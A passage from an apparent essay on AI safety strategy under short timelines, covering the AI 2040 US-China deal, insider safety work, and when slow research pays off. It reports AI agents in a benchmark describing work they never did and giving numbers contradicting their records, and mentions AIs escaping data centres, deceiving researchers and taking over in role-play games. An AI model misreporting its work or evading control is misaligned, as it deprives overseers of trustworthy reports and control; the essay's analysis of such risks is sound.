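In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published a detailed proposal for a future with a lot of political will. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US election, and the new president has five options. Some have the same letters as Greenblatt's plans but mean different things. Plan D lets the companies race. Plan C slows them by a few months at most, so that the United States stays ahead of China. Plan B does the same and also sabotages Chinese AI. Plan S shuts AI development down. Plan A is the deal with China.

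In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Under the deal, development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up inspections, and then continues cautiously. In *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the countries make cheating difficult by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tracing the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says these steps should work even if each side expects the other to cheat.

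Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs roughly as capable as the best human experts, which they hope to contain even if misaligned. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, defended the proposal in July in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would regulate its own companies, and developers would have to publish their research methods so that outsiders could check them. If the deal broke down, the data centres built since the deal began would be destroyed. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its new ones in Canada, so that they could be destroyed without starting a war.

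The authors put the chance of this deal, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even with the deal, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The chance of getting the deal and avoiding total catastrophe is therefore about 4–17%.

Working toward the deal could still be an excellent choice. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. If the risk without a deal is 50%, each percentage point added to the deal's chances lowers the risk by at least 0.01 × (50% − 15%) = 35 basis points. Someone who raised its chances by a fifth of a point would lower the risk by about 7 basis points, slightly more than the hypothetical alignment theory that ranked first among the three projects compared earlier.

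Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks China would take the request more seriously if America had already made real sacrifices. Chinese progress also depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too, although China might catch up a little.

This order means the plan can bring some benefit even if the full deal fails. Suppose American regulation has a 30% chance of passing, and China then has a 40% chance of matching it. The full deal has only a 12% chance, but some of the benefit arrives in 30% of futures.

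Preparing plans in advance also saves time, which has become more important since July. Kokotajlo's median forecast in July for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and the deal in the story starts in 2029. The November forecasts described earlier give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so a deal on the story's schedule may well come too late. Faster progress might also frighten governments into acting sooner, so it isn't clear whether the estimate of 5–20% should rise or fall.

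### Why prepare for something unlikely?

Political will can appear suddenly, and by then it may be too late to start preparing. This is a stronger reason to spend years on a plan than Kokotajlo's remark to Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen. His point doesn't justify years of work on its own, because a recommendation that nobody follows does no good.

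Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people with a plausible plan ready have an advantage. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz points to Covid, when governments that would have dismissed months of lockdown in January 2020 soon imposed it. Kokotajlo adds that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. These examples show that politics can change quickly, but not how often governments adopt plans prepared in advance.

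The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated. Players acting as president often let events get out of hand and then reverse course after a particular incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. The players were guessing, and some of the games were part of the research for *AI 2027*, so this is weak evidence about real presidents. But it does suggest preparing for political will that arrives late and suddenly.

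Inspections are the clearest case for starting early. According to Alexander, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If both governments suddenly wanted a deal six months before the critical moment, they could use that technology only if someone had already built it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis that makes both governments willing to make a deal, and preparation would raise the chance that they then reach a working one from 20% to 50%. The overall chance of a working deal would rise from 4% to 10%, even though the crisis is no more likely. If each added percentage point cuts risk by 0.35 percentage points, preparation would cut risk by 2.1 percentage points, with credit shared among everyone who prepared.

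Preparing a deal also costs much less than adopting one. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at under $10 billion. Adopting the deal would restrict a whole industry. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but he says adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure which of those futures he is in. He proposes that the two sides agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. People who expect AI to stay ordinary could accept this because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have already crossed several supposed red lines.

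### Too many unlikely steps?

Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to the plan was that too many improbable things had to go right. He then decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available. But a plan can be the best available and still be too unlikely to succeed to be worth working on.

Greenblatt offers a stronger defence. He agrees that the deal is unlikely, but thinks that partial or badly executed versions would still help, and that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to accomplish quite a lot. If so, the calculation should include many moderately useful agreements as well as the complete one.

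Kokotajlo guesses that total research transparency is the least likely part of the plan. About ten of the role-playing exercises began with the two countries already wanting a deal, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the countries limited computing power without being able to see how anyone used it. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. An agreement without transparency might therefore count as "something like" the deal but provide much less safety.

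Other critics doubt that the two governments could agree. One argues that China might accept equality with America in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent, while another thinks America would insist on permanent superiority. Alexander describes the deal as an enforced tie, which should appeal to China because it is currently losing. But Kokotajlo says the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, and a tie in capabilities may not satisfy China if America still owns far more of the hardware. Mowshowitz admits it would be difficult at best to find terms both sides could accept, but thinks they would have so much to gain that they might succeed.

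### Could a failed deal make things worse?

The deal carries a danger that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", because it limits what developers may do with their chips but lets the number of chips grow. If it collapsed, developers could resume racing with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and AI would improve much faster than if there had never been a deal.

The plan to destroy new data centres is meant to prevent this. Kokotajlo expects that even a broken deal would leave people no worse off than no deal, because they would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. Davidson's alternative would restrict new hardware and let software improve. Kokotajlo considers it reasonable but prefers his own version, because soldiers can destroy a data centre but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also help if the safest kinds of AI turned out to need ten times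 as much computing power.

Whether the danger should stop people from seeking a deal depends mostly on how bad things would be without one. Let r₀ be the risk without a deal, r₁ the risk if the deal lasts and r₂ the risk if it collapses. The deal reduces risk as long as its chance of collapsing is below

(r₀ − r₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

Suppose the risk is 7% if a deal lasts and 75% if it collapses. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 50% should want the deal unless its chance of collapse is above 63%. For someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 10%, that cutoff is about 4%.

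The low figure is plausible. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a version of the dry-tinder objection with an assumed 10% risk of extinction, because a shortage of chips might otherwise have prevented very fast progress. The reviewer doubts that speed is a major cause of risk and expects people's knowledge of alignment to matter too. If the reviewer is right, r₂ is lower, and a deal can be worth having even if it has a fairly high chance of collapsing.

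Kokotajlo considers collapse less likely than regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. He is especially worried about such mistakes in the first years, when regulators have the least experience.

### Hidden projects and efficient algorithms

A country could also sign the deal and cheat. The authors think inspectors could trace about 98.5% of China's chips, leaving 1.5% for a possible secret project. Alexander reports their estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

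In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the story's pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. One of the authors answered that progress depends heavily on computing power. The secret project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, while the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of those would be used for AI research, so the secret project would have about 0.5% as much computing power as open research had before the pause.

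That answer depends on the assumption that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Another commenter expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which inspecting large data centres wouldn't help. The commenter wanted to restrict the spread of research, but the deal requires companies to publish it.

The authors expect compulsory publication to slow algorithmic progress, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can copy. But according to one commenter, co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Secrecy has its own problems. One author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories,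 both governments would learn of any breakthrough and could secretly use it.

Another critic imagined regulating an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. American regulators, who are also dealing with complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish, take months to notice the danger, and by then others have copied the method. The critic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two through such regulation, but trusted them much more to control physical things such as chips and factories.

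This seems the most serious technical objection. The deal lets the number of chips grow, so an unexpected algorithm would appear when there was far more hardware to run it on. Restricting hardware would reduce that danger but do less to stop a better algorithm from spreading.

### Would a longer halt be better?

The same critic proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The critic thought that if the agreement then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give governments time to negotiate a new one.

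One of the authors replied that this might be as good as their own plan or better, but worried about secret projects. In a world with few computers, even 100,000 hidden chips could give a country a large advantage, and there would be no open research to stay ahead of the secret project. The critic answered that chips probably wear out after about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would very likely find a secret project and bomb it.

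The disagreement is about how long agreements last. Alexander notes that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also thinks the risks from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up if the world waits too long for AI that could help with them. Kokotajlo says he might support a full shutdown if he were convinced that a stable deal could last for decades.

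Nate Soares of MIRI doubts the deal would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. But he thinks attempting the deal might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down. Supporters of the deal and supporters of a shutdown could therefore do much of the same preparation, including work on tracing chips and monitoring data centres.

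### Preparing for almost no political will

Greenblatt's Plan D closely resembles the future Shlegeris described in *Ten people on the inside*, and the two developed many of the ideas together. Plan D is the opposite bet from a plan that needs political support, because it assumes a careless company instead of cautious governments. In this future, ten worried employees have some freedom because the company, like many start-ups, lets people choose their own work. They keep that freedom only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

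Shlegeris expects this lack of will, at least at some of the competing companies, mainly if AI arrives soon. The two bets therefore complement each other. If the critical moment comes in 2027, there may be no time to build inspection technology, let alone agree on a treaty, but ten people who already work at the company could still do something. An agreement is more likely if the moment comes in the 2030s.

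The best safety work depends on how AI companies compare with their competitors. If one careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris thinks more cautious companies should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader could adopt. If several companies are about equally advanced and only some are careless, the worried staff at a careless one should focus on preventing a catastrophe there, since people elsewhere can do research that every company can use.

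Each group can also achieve less when several companies are careless. Suppose two companies each have an independent 30% chance of causing a takeover, so the total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. If ten people at one company cut its risk by 10 points, to 20%, the total falls by only 7 points, to 44%, because the other company might still cause a takeover. If people at both companies succeed, the total falls to 36%. Shlegeris wants every major developer to have at least a few such people.

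That affects whether worried employees should resign. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, although his advice depends on their skills. He thinks one more person makes much less difference at Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safety measures in place.

Several commenters thought even this modest plan was too hopeful. A company might keep its teams so separate that the ten never learn what others are doing, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. Once AI can do most of the work, a company might leave its most important project to a small, secretive group. Another commenter thought ten safety researchers chosen at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, and a defender of the plan conceded that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

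Even a small reduction in risk under Plan D would be useful, though. With the invented figures used earlier, Plan D has a 40% probability, so lowering its risk by one percentage point lowers overall risk by 40 basis points. That is about the same as the benefit of adding one percentage point to the chance of the AI 2040 deal. The better choice depends on which of the two a person could more easily do, and that will often differ between someone already employed at a careless company and someone who knows how to build inspection equipment.

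The people who proposed the AI 2040 deal don't rely on it alone. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft that Greenblatt helped write for a responsible company with only the limited time of a Plan C future. Kokotajlo's list of policies to adopt before any deal includes legal protection for whistleblowers, which would also help worried employees at a careless company.

The ten employees might create some of the political will that their company lacks. One of the jobs Shlegeris gives them is to collect concrete evidence of risk, which could persuade the company or a government to do more and move the world towards a safer plan. A commenter warned that a very irresponsible company might forbid them to publish such evidence or stop the research, but added that it might also be more sceptical of evidence from outside.

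## Is slow research worth starting when AI may arrive soon?

Toby Ord estimates that a book about AI risk takes about five years to do much good. That includes the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, plus a year or more for it to gain much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, so a new book has 80% of the expected value it would have if there were certain to be enough time.

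Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he believed for a while that it was too late to write another. He now thinks he gave this concern too much weight.

If a project is worthless when AI arrives before it pays off, and the chance of that is q, its expected value is 1 − q times what it would otherwise be. By the earlier rule for long shots, the project is the better choice only if it would be more than 1 / (1 − q) times as valuable, when it pays off in time, as a project that pays off at once.

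| Chance that AI arrives first | Value kept | How many times as good the project has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |

If someone's probability that AI will arrive before a slow project pays off rises from 20% to 50%, the project loses less than half its expected value. A smaller rise, from 90% to 99%, removes nine tenths of the value that was left. So people who think AI is very near most need to be exact about their credences.

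The 80% is a little too high, because the book would do its good over time rather than on one day. If AI arrives a year after the book becomes influential, readers have only a year to act on it. The problem is worse for anything that grows. An organisation that grows by 25% a year doubles in size about every three years, so roughly half of all its work happens in the most recent three. If AI arrives three years earlier than the founders expected, they lose about half of the work they had planned on.

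### How soon is too soon?

Human intelligence enhancement is among the slowest kinds of safety work. One advocate of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, complains that several funders have turned it down because, roughly, AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. The advocate suspects they haven't worked out what they mean by this. If they mean a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, it should matter a great deal to them whether the right number is 90% or 40%.

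In the table, a project that needs 20 years keeps 60% of its value if the chance of AGI arriving by then is 40%. It has to be 1.7 times as good as a quick project to be worth as much. At 90%, it has to be ten times as good. A funder could reasonably fund the project in the first case and reject it in the second, though "AGI is near" describes both. Twenty years may be optimistic, since the children have to grow up and then learn the field. If that takes 25 years, the project keeps about 10% of its value under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, and his group has since shortened its forecasts.

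A funder might also doubt that enhancement would help, even if there were enough time for it. The advocate thinks alignment takes more brainpower than building AGI, partly because the feedback is much worse. Developers can see whether a system is getting better at a task, but they can't easily see whether it will keep the same goals once it is much smarter. In the discussion, one sceptic replied that more intelligent people might simply build AGI faster, or might still not be clever enough to align it. Another participant, who considered the leaders of AI companies considerably smarter than themself, thought those leaders still reasoned worse about the danger. A third said that Newton and Maxwell probably needed more brilliance than the inventors of decent steam engines, but that developing steam engines took society more work.

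The advocate conceded that the case would be much weaker if the brightest young people turned out to be enthusiastic about building AGI. I find the question of what enhanced people would do harder than the question of timing, and a funder has to answer both. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives first, and a 50% chance that enhancement would help if it didn't, should require a payoff 20 times as large as if success were certain.

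### Urgent work first, slow work later

It may be possible to do both urgent and slow work. In the earlier example, doing the urgent project A first and then the slow project C, if there was still time, beat doing C alone. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives the basic reason for this order, which is that only people working today can address the risks that come early, while many people will be able to address those that come late.

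Waiting also changes the odds. In the earlier split, the early future had a 30% chance, the middle 45% and the late 25%. If the early period passes without transformative AI, you divide the other two by the remaining 70%, which raises the middle future to 64% and the late one to 36%. A project that needs the late future is then a better bet than it was when you put it off, as long as the delay has reduced its effect by less than 30%.

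That calculation assumes that while you wait, you learn only that AI hasn't arrived, but you also learn how fast it is improving. Between August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved sharply earlier even though transformative AI hadn't arrived.

Postponing a project by two years matters only if AI arrives in the two years after the original finishing date. If AI arrives earlier, the project would have been too late anyway, and if AI arrives later, the project still finishes in time. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years and a 50% chance that it arrives within about twelve, or roughly 4.3 percentage points for each year in between. If he started his book two years late, it would keep about 71% of its value instead of 80%. That seems a modest loss in exchange for two years of urgent work.

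The danger in putting off slow research is that it may never start. Suppose every two-year period seems to have a 30% chance of bringing transformative AI. Urgent work will then look as attractive at the start of the fifth period as at the start of the first. There is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that ten years pass without transformative AI. A ten-year project could have been finished in that time, but nobody will have begun it. Anyone who adopts the ordering argument should probably decide in advance what date or evidence would make them switch to slow research.

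### Two older papers on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord recommended nearly the opposite order. He thought people should spend the following decade mostly building up their ability to help, and leave most research on specific risks for the decades after that.

Ord's main reason was *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that it was the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

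Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Changing a movement's direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. The earlier someone gets a degree or improves an organisation, the more time there is to benefit. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also mentioned *serial depth*, meaning that some work has to happen in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

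Ord's argument depended on having time, and he expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. He based this on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. At a growth rate of 25% a year, one hour becomes a hundred in about 21 years, but only about 15 in 12 years and three in five years. Someone who now expects AI in five years can accept all of Ord's mechanisms and still conclude that most recruiting should give way to direct work.

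Cotton-Barratt built on Ord's paper by asking what happens when people don't know the date. He split the possibilities into "soon", meaning within 20 years of 2015, and "later", meaning the 50 years after that. Since nobody knew how hard AI safety was, he assumed logarithmic returns, the pattern described earlier in which doubling the total work halves the value of an extra hour. The value of work on the soon problem, relative to work on the later one, is then

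v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how well people can aim their work at it today, and r is the total amount of work it will ever receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Comparison | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon against later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
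| How well aimed today's work is, soon against later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work, later against soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, later against soon | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an hour spent on the problem of AI arriving soon was worth about three times as much as an hour spent on the problem of AI arriving later, even though AI was much less likely to arrive soon.

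Cotton-Barratt's second model uses the last row of the table. It assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the solution is needed. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same whenever AI arrives, and only the amount of work each problem has had so far matters. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as the earlier one. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and concluded that work for futures where AI arrives late is mainly useful for attracting more work, which is also Ord's point about growth.

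The ranges are too wide to support a firm conclusion. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153, though any one person may not have held either set of extreme views. The warning not to neglect an unlikely early future has aged best. A ratio of 0.22 means the typical researcher gave "soon" only about an 18% chance, assuming AI arrived within 70 years. The "soon" period runs to 2035, and Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures give a 63% chance of expert-level AI before 2033.

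### Work that can't be hurried

The ordering argument is weakest for work that has to happen in sequence. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, argues against saving effort for the final stretch, when researchers will have something close to AGI and will know much more about it. He accepts that some safety work has to wait until then, since nobody can check AGI's source code for bugs before it exists. But researchers will be in a hurry by then, because someone less careful may deploy AGI before they do, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make most work go ten times as fast.

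Byrnes expects new concepts to take the longest. Researchers may need years to work out the right questions and more years to persuade everyone else, particularly if the ideas are counterintuitive. He thinks evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance partly because the holdouts died. Complicated tools take time to design and debug. A safety idea can also influence which kind of AI people build, but only if it comes before one approach is far ahead of the others.

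Researchers who see a problem in a working system may still fail to solve it. They could watch a near-AGI deceive them and respond with a patch that only teaches it to hide the deception better. Or they might find that the whole approach is wrong and have no time to start again.

Nearsightedness also makes waiting risky. Ord's researcher wastes a decade by starting before she can see the problem clearly, while Byrnes's researcher sees it clearly only months before AI arrives. Which mistake is worse depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence. If a theory takes 15 years of sequential work and AI arrives in 25, you can wait ten years and still finish in time, but if it takes 24, you can wait only one.

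One reply to Byrnes challenged the premise that researchers' time is what matters. If AI does most of the research in the last year or two, the outcome may depend on how much of that AI works on safety. The commenter imagined three leading developers, one of them focused on safety, so perhaps a third of the automated research would go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight developers, and the share might be only an eighth. The fractions are guesses, and the commenter listed several assumptions behind them, including that AI could do useful alignment research before it became dangerous.

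### Leaving the rest to AI

If AI can continue research that people have started, slow research may be worth starting even for someone who is sure that AI will arrive early. Vladimir Nesov makes this argument in his 2025 post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He imagines a line of theoretical research that would take humans decades to finish. When AI systems able to do research appear, people will have to tell them what to work on, and they can only point to directions that somebody has already made fairly clear. Without the half-finished theory, they would have to rely much more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth pursuing.

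Nesov thinks this applies mostly to subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Work on monitoring today's models is more directly useful if AI arrives soon.

His argument adds a term to the discount. Let h be the share of a project's full value that it still has when AI arrives before people have finished it. The project then keeps

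(1 − q) + q × h

| Chance that AI arrives first | Kept if h = 0 | Kept if h = 10% | Kept if h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 55% |

For Ord, handing the work over hardly matters. For someone at 90%, even a small h nearly doubles the value of slow research.

One reader who disagreed with Nesov guessed that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful, which means h = 10% if the guess refers to futures where AI arrives first. Half a paper on decision theory is probably more useful to a future AI than nothing, but the reader's main objection was that the same hours could go into monitoring, interpretability or policy. At q = 90% and h = 10%, the slow project has to be more than five times as good as the quick one to be the better choice.

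The reader also asked how anyone knows that present theory is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, passing it on might entrench a mistake, in which case h would be negative. A project with a 90% chance of being overtaken would keep only 1% of its full value if the hand-over did harm equal to 10% of that value. The third objection was that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but engineers have just as obvious a motive to believe that only engineering matters.

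Others doubted that the AI would ever be assigned this research. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought that AI companies would direct the AI researchers, who therefore wouldn't pursue a theory that company leaders didn't respect. Another replied that anyone can already prompt a leading model to work on their own ideas, and that outsiders won't need permission as long as one company keeps selling access. The counterargument was that once AI can do research, companies may prefer to keep most of their chips for themselves, and if progress speeds up, a public model 90 days behind the best one could be far weaker.

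Spending inside the companies gives this worry some support. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At the median rate, a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000, which few independent theorists could pay.

The discussion also suggested that people who expect to hand their work over to AI should leave heavy engineering until AI makes it easy, work out how anyone would recognise a correct answer, and start any work that has to run for a long time. One commenter's example was ageing research, much of which involves recording very slow changes in people. An AI could analyse 20 years of such records in an afternoon, but only if somebody had begun collecting them 20 years earlier.

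### How well does AI take up open-ended research?

The size of h is partly an empirical question, and several groups tested something like it in 2026. The test closest to Nesov's proposal is a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to choose one of their own papers, propose an unpublished follow-up and state what a successful one would have to establish. Nine AI agents each received 15 of these assignments, with no time limit. Each assignment came with the original paper, its code and data, and the scientist's conditions for success.

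None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. The judging was strict, since a single failed item was enough to reject a paper, and the judge was itself an AI model. Even so, these agents fell short despite having a direction chosen by an expert and a description of success, which is what Nesov hopes to leave behind for them.

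In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

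The agents started with hypotheses similar to the human authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but a second run with a different model failed in much the same ways. A human researcher who had already learned which ideas deserve persistence could supply some of the judgement the agents lacked, which is a point in Nesov's favour.

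Agents do much better when someone has chosen the test in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Judging whether a set of experiments shows that a future AI is safe is a fuzzy task, and human judgement on it is systematically unreliable. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers then concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but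 in AI safety people might discover them by deploying a misaligned AI.

So h probably varies a lot between projects. A theory whose remaining questions are precise conjectures could be worth nearly as much to an AI as to a human successor. If a theory still lacks its basic concepts, h might be close to zero, or negative if the AI supplies concepts that are convincing but wrong. A theorist who takes Nesov's argument seriously should therefore put more effort into making questions precise than into answering them.

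All these results describe current systems, which are improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, though its agents still did little high-level planning (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). In November the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

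Nesov's argument depends on a period when AI can advance theoretical work and people still have time to use the results. That period could be short, depending on which abilities AI gains first. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers who make AI more capable can usually measure their progress, while alignment researchers often can't. If AI masters measurable work first, it will speed up the development of dangerous systems before it can help much with theory.

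### A bet from 2016

Paul Christiano faced a version of this choice in 2016. Nobody knew what kind of AI would eventually match humans, and many people thought it would take new ideas about intelligence. That November, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should give most attention to prosaic AGI, his term for AGI built by scaling up known methods. He claimed only that the chance of this happening was more than 10%.

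Part of his case was that people could start immediately. He admitted that researchers might be several times more efficient with the finished AI in front of them, but he thought it wouldn't give them the missing ideas. He also argued that uncertainty about the details didn't justify waiting. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown feature of the design, and the likeliest version has a 25% chance. If you work on that version now, you can expect at least a quarter of the progress you would make if you knew the answer, so knowing would make you at most four times as productive.

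He also thought known methods were more likely to matter if AGI came soon, because there would be less time to discover new ones. He guessed that, because of diminishing returns, an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. On that guess, someone who put a 20% chance on AI arriving within 15 years should have given that scenario about 71% of the weight (2.0 out of 2.8).

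Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, and that if they were right, it was urgent to find out. Strong evidence that known methods couldn't produce safe AI might persuade developers to change course or coordinate, but developers who learned this at the last minute would have no time to catch up.

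After finishing his doctorate in 2017, Christiano joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which is much closer to the future he chose to prepare for than to one in which AI had to wait for a new theory of intelligence. Researchers who started early had years of practice with such systems by the time the systems mattered.

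One successful bet is weak evidence for a method of choosing bets, since the people who prepared for other kinds of AI get less attention now. Christiano's reasons would have been just as good if something else had replaced neural networks in 2020. It's also unclear how much his choice achieved. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was still optimistic about techniques such as interpretability and training against deliberately difficult examples, while MIRI thought his proposals obscured the core difficulties of alignment. He wasn't yet convinced that alignment had a deep core difficulty.

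## How far can such estimates be trusted?

Every calculation of expected impact depends on guesses, such as Christiano's guess that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived early. Projects A, B and C show how much a wrong guess can matter. When the early, middle and late futures had probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, C had the highest expected impact, at 6.45 basis points, followed by A at 5.05 and B at 4.60.

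Suppose you move an amount x of probability from the late future to the early one. A does 9 basis points more good in the early future than in the late one, and C does 24 less, so their expected impacts become:

- A: 5.05 + 9x
- C: 6.45 − 24x

These are equal when x = 1.40 / 33, or about 4.2 percentage points, so C is worse than A once the late future's probability falls below about 21%. Few people could say whether they give the late future a 25% or a 20% chance, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by much more than four points between August and November 2026.

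Several small errors can also add up. Suppose C's effect in the late future is 10% lower than estimated, A's effect in the early future is 10% higher, and two percentage points of probability should move from the late future to the early one. None of these errors would change the ranking by itself, but together they put A ahead of C, with 5.55 basis points to C's 5.42.

A wrong choice does little harm when the options are nearly equal. If the late future's probability is really 20% and the early future's is 35%, someone who chooses C gives up only a quarter of a basis point (5.50 − 5.25). If the true figures are 10% and 45%, they give up 3.55 basis points, more than half of what A would have achieved. So whether the estimates could be badly wrong matters more than exactly where the ranking changes.

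### The optimiser's curse

Even if your estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, the option you rank first will probably turn out worse than you estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. An option can rank first because it is good or because you overestimated it, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select for both.

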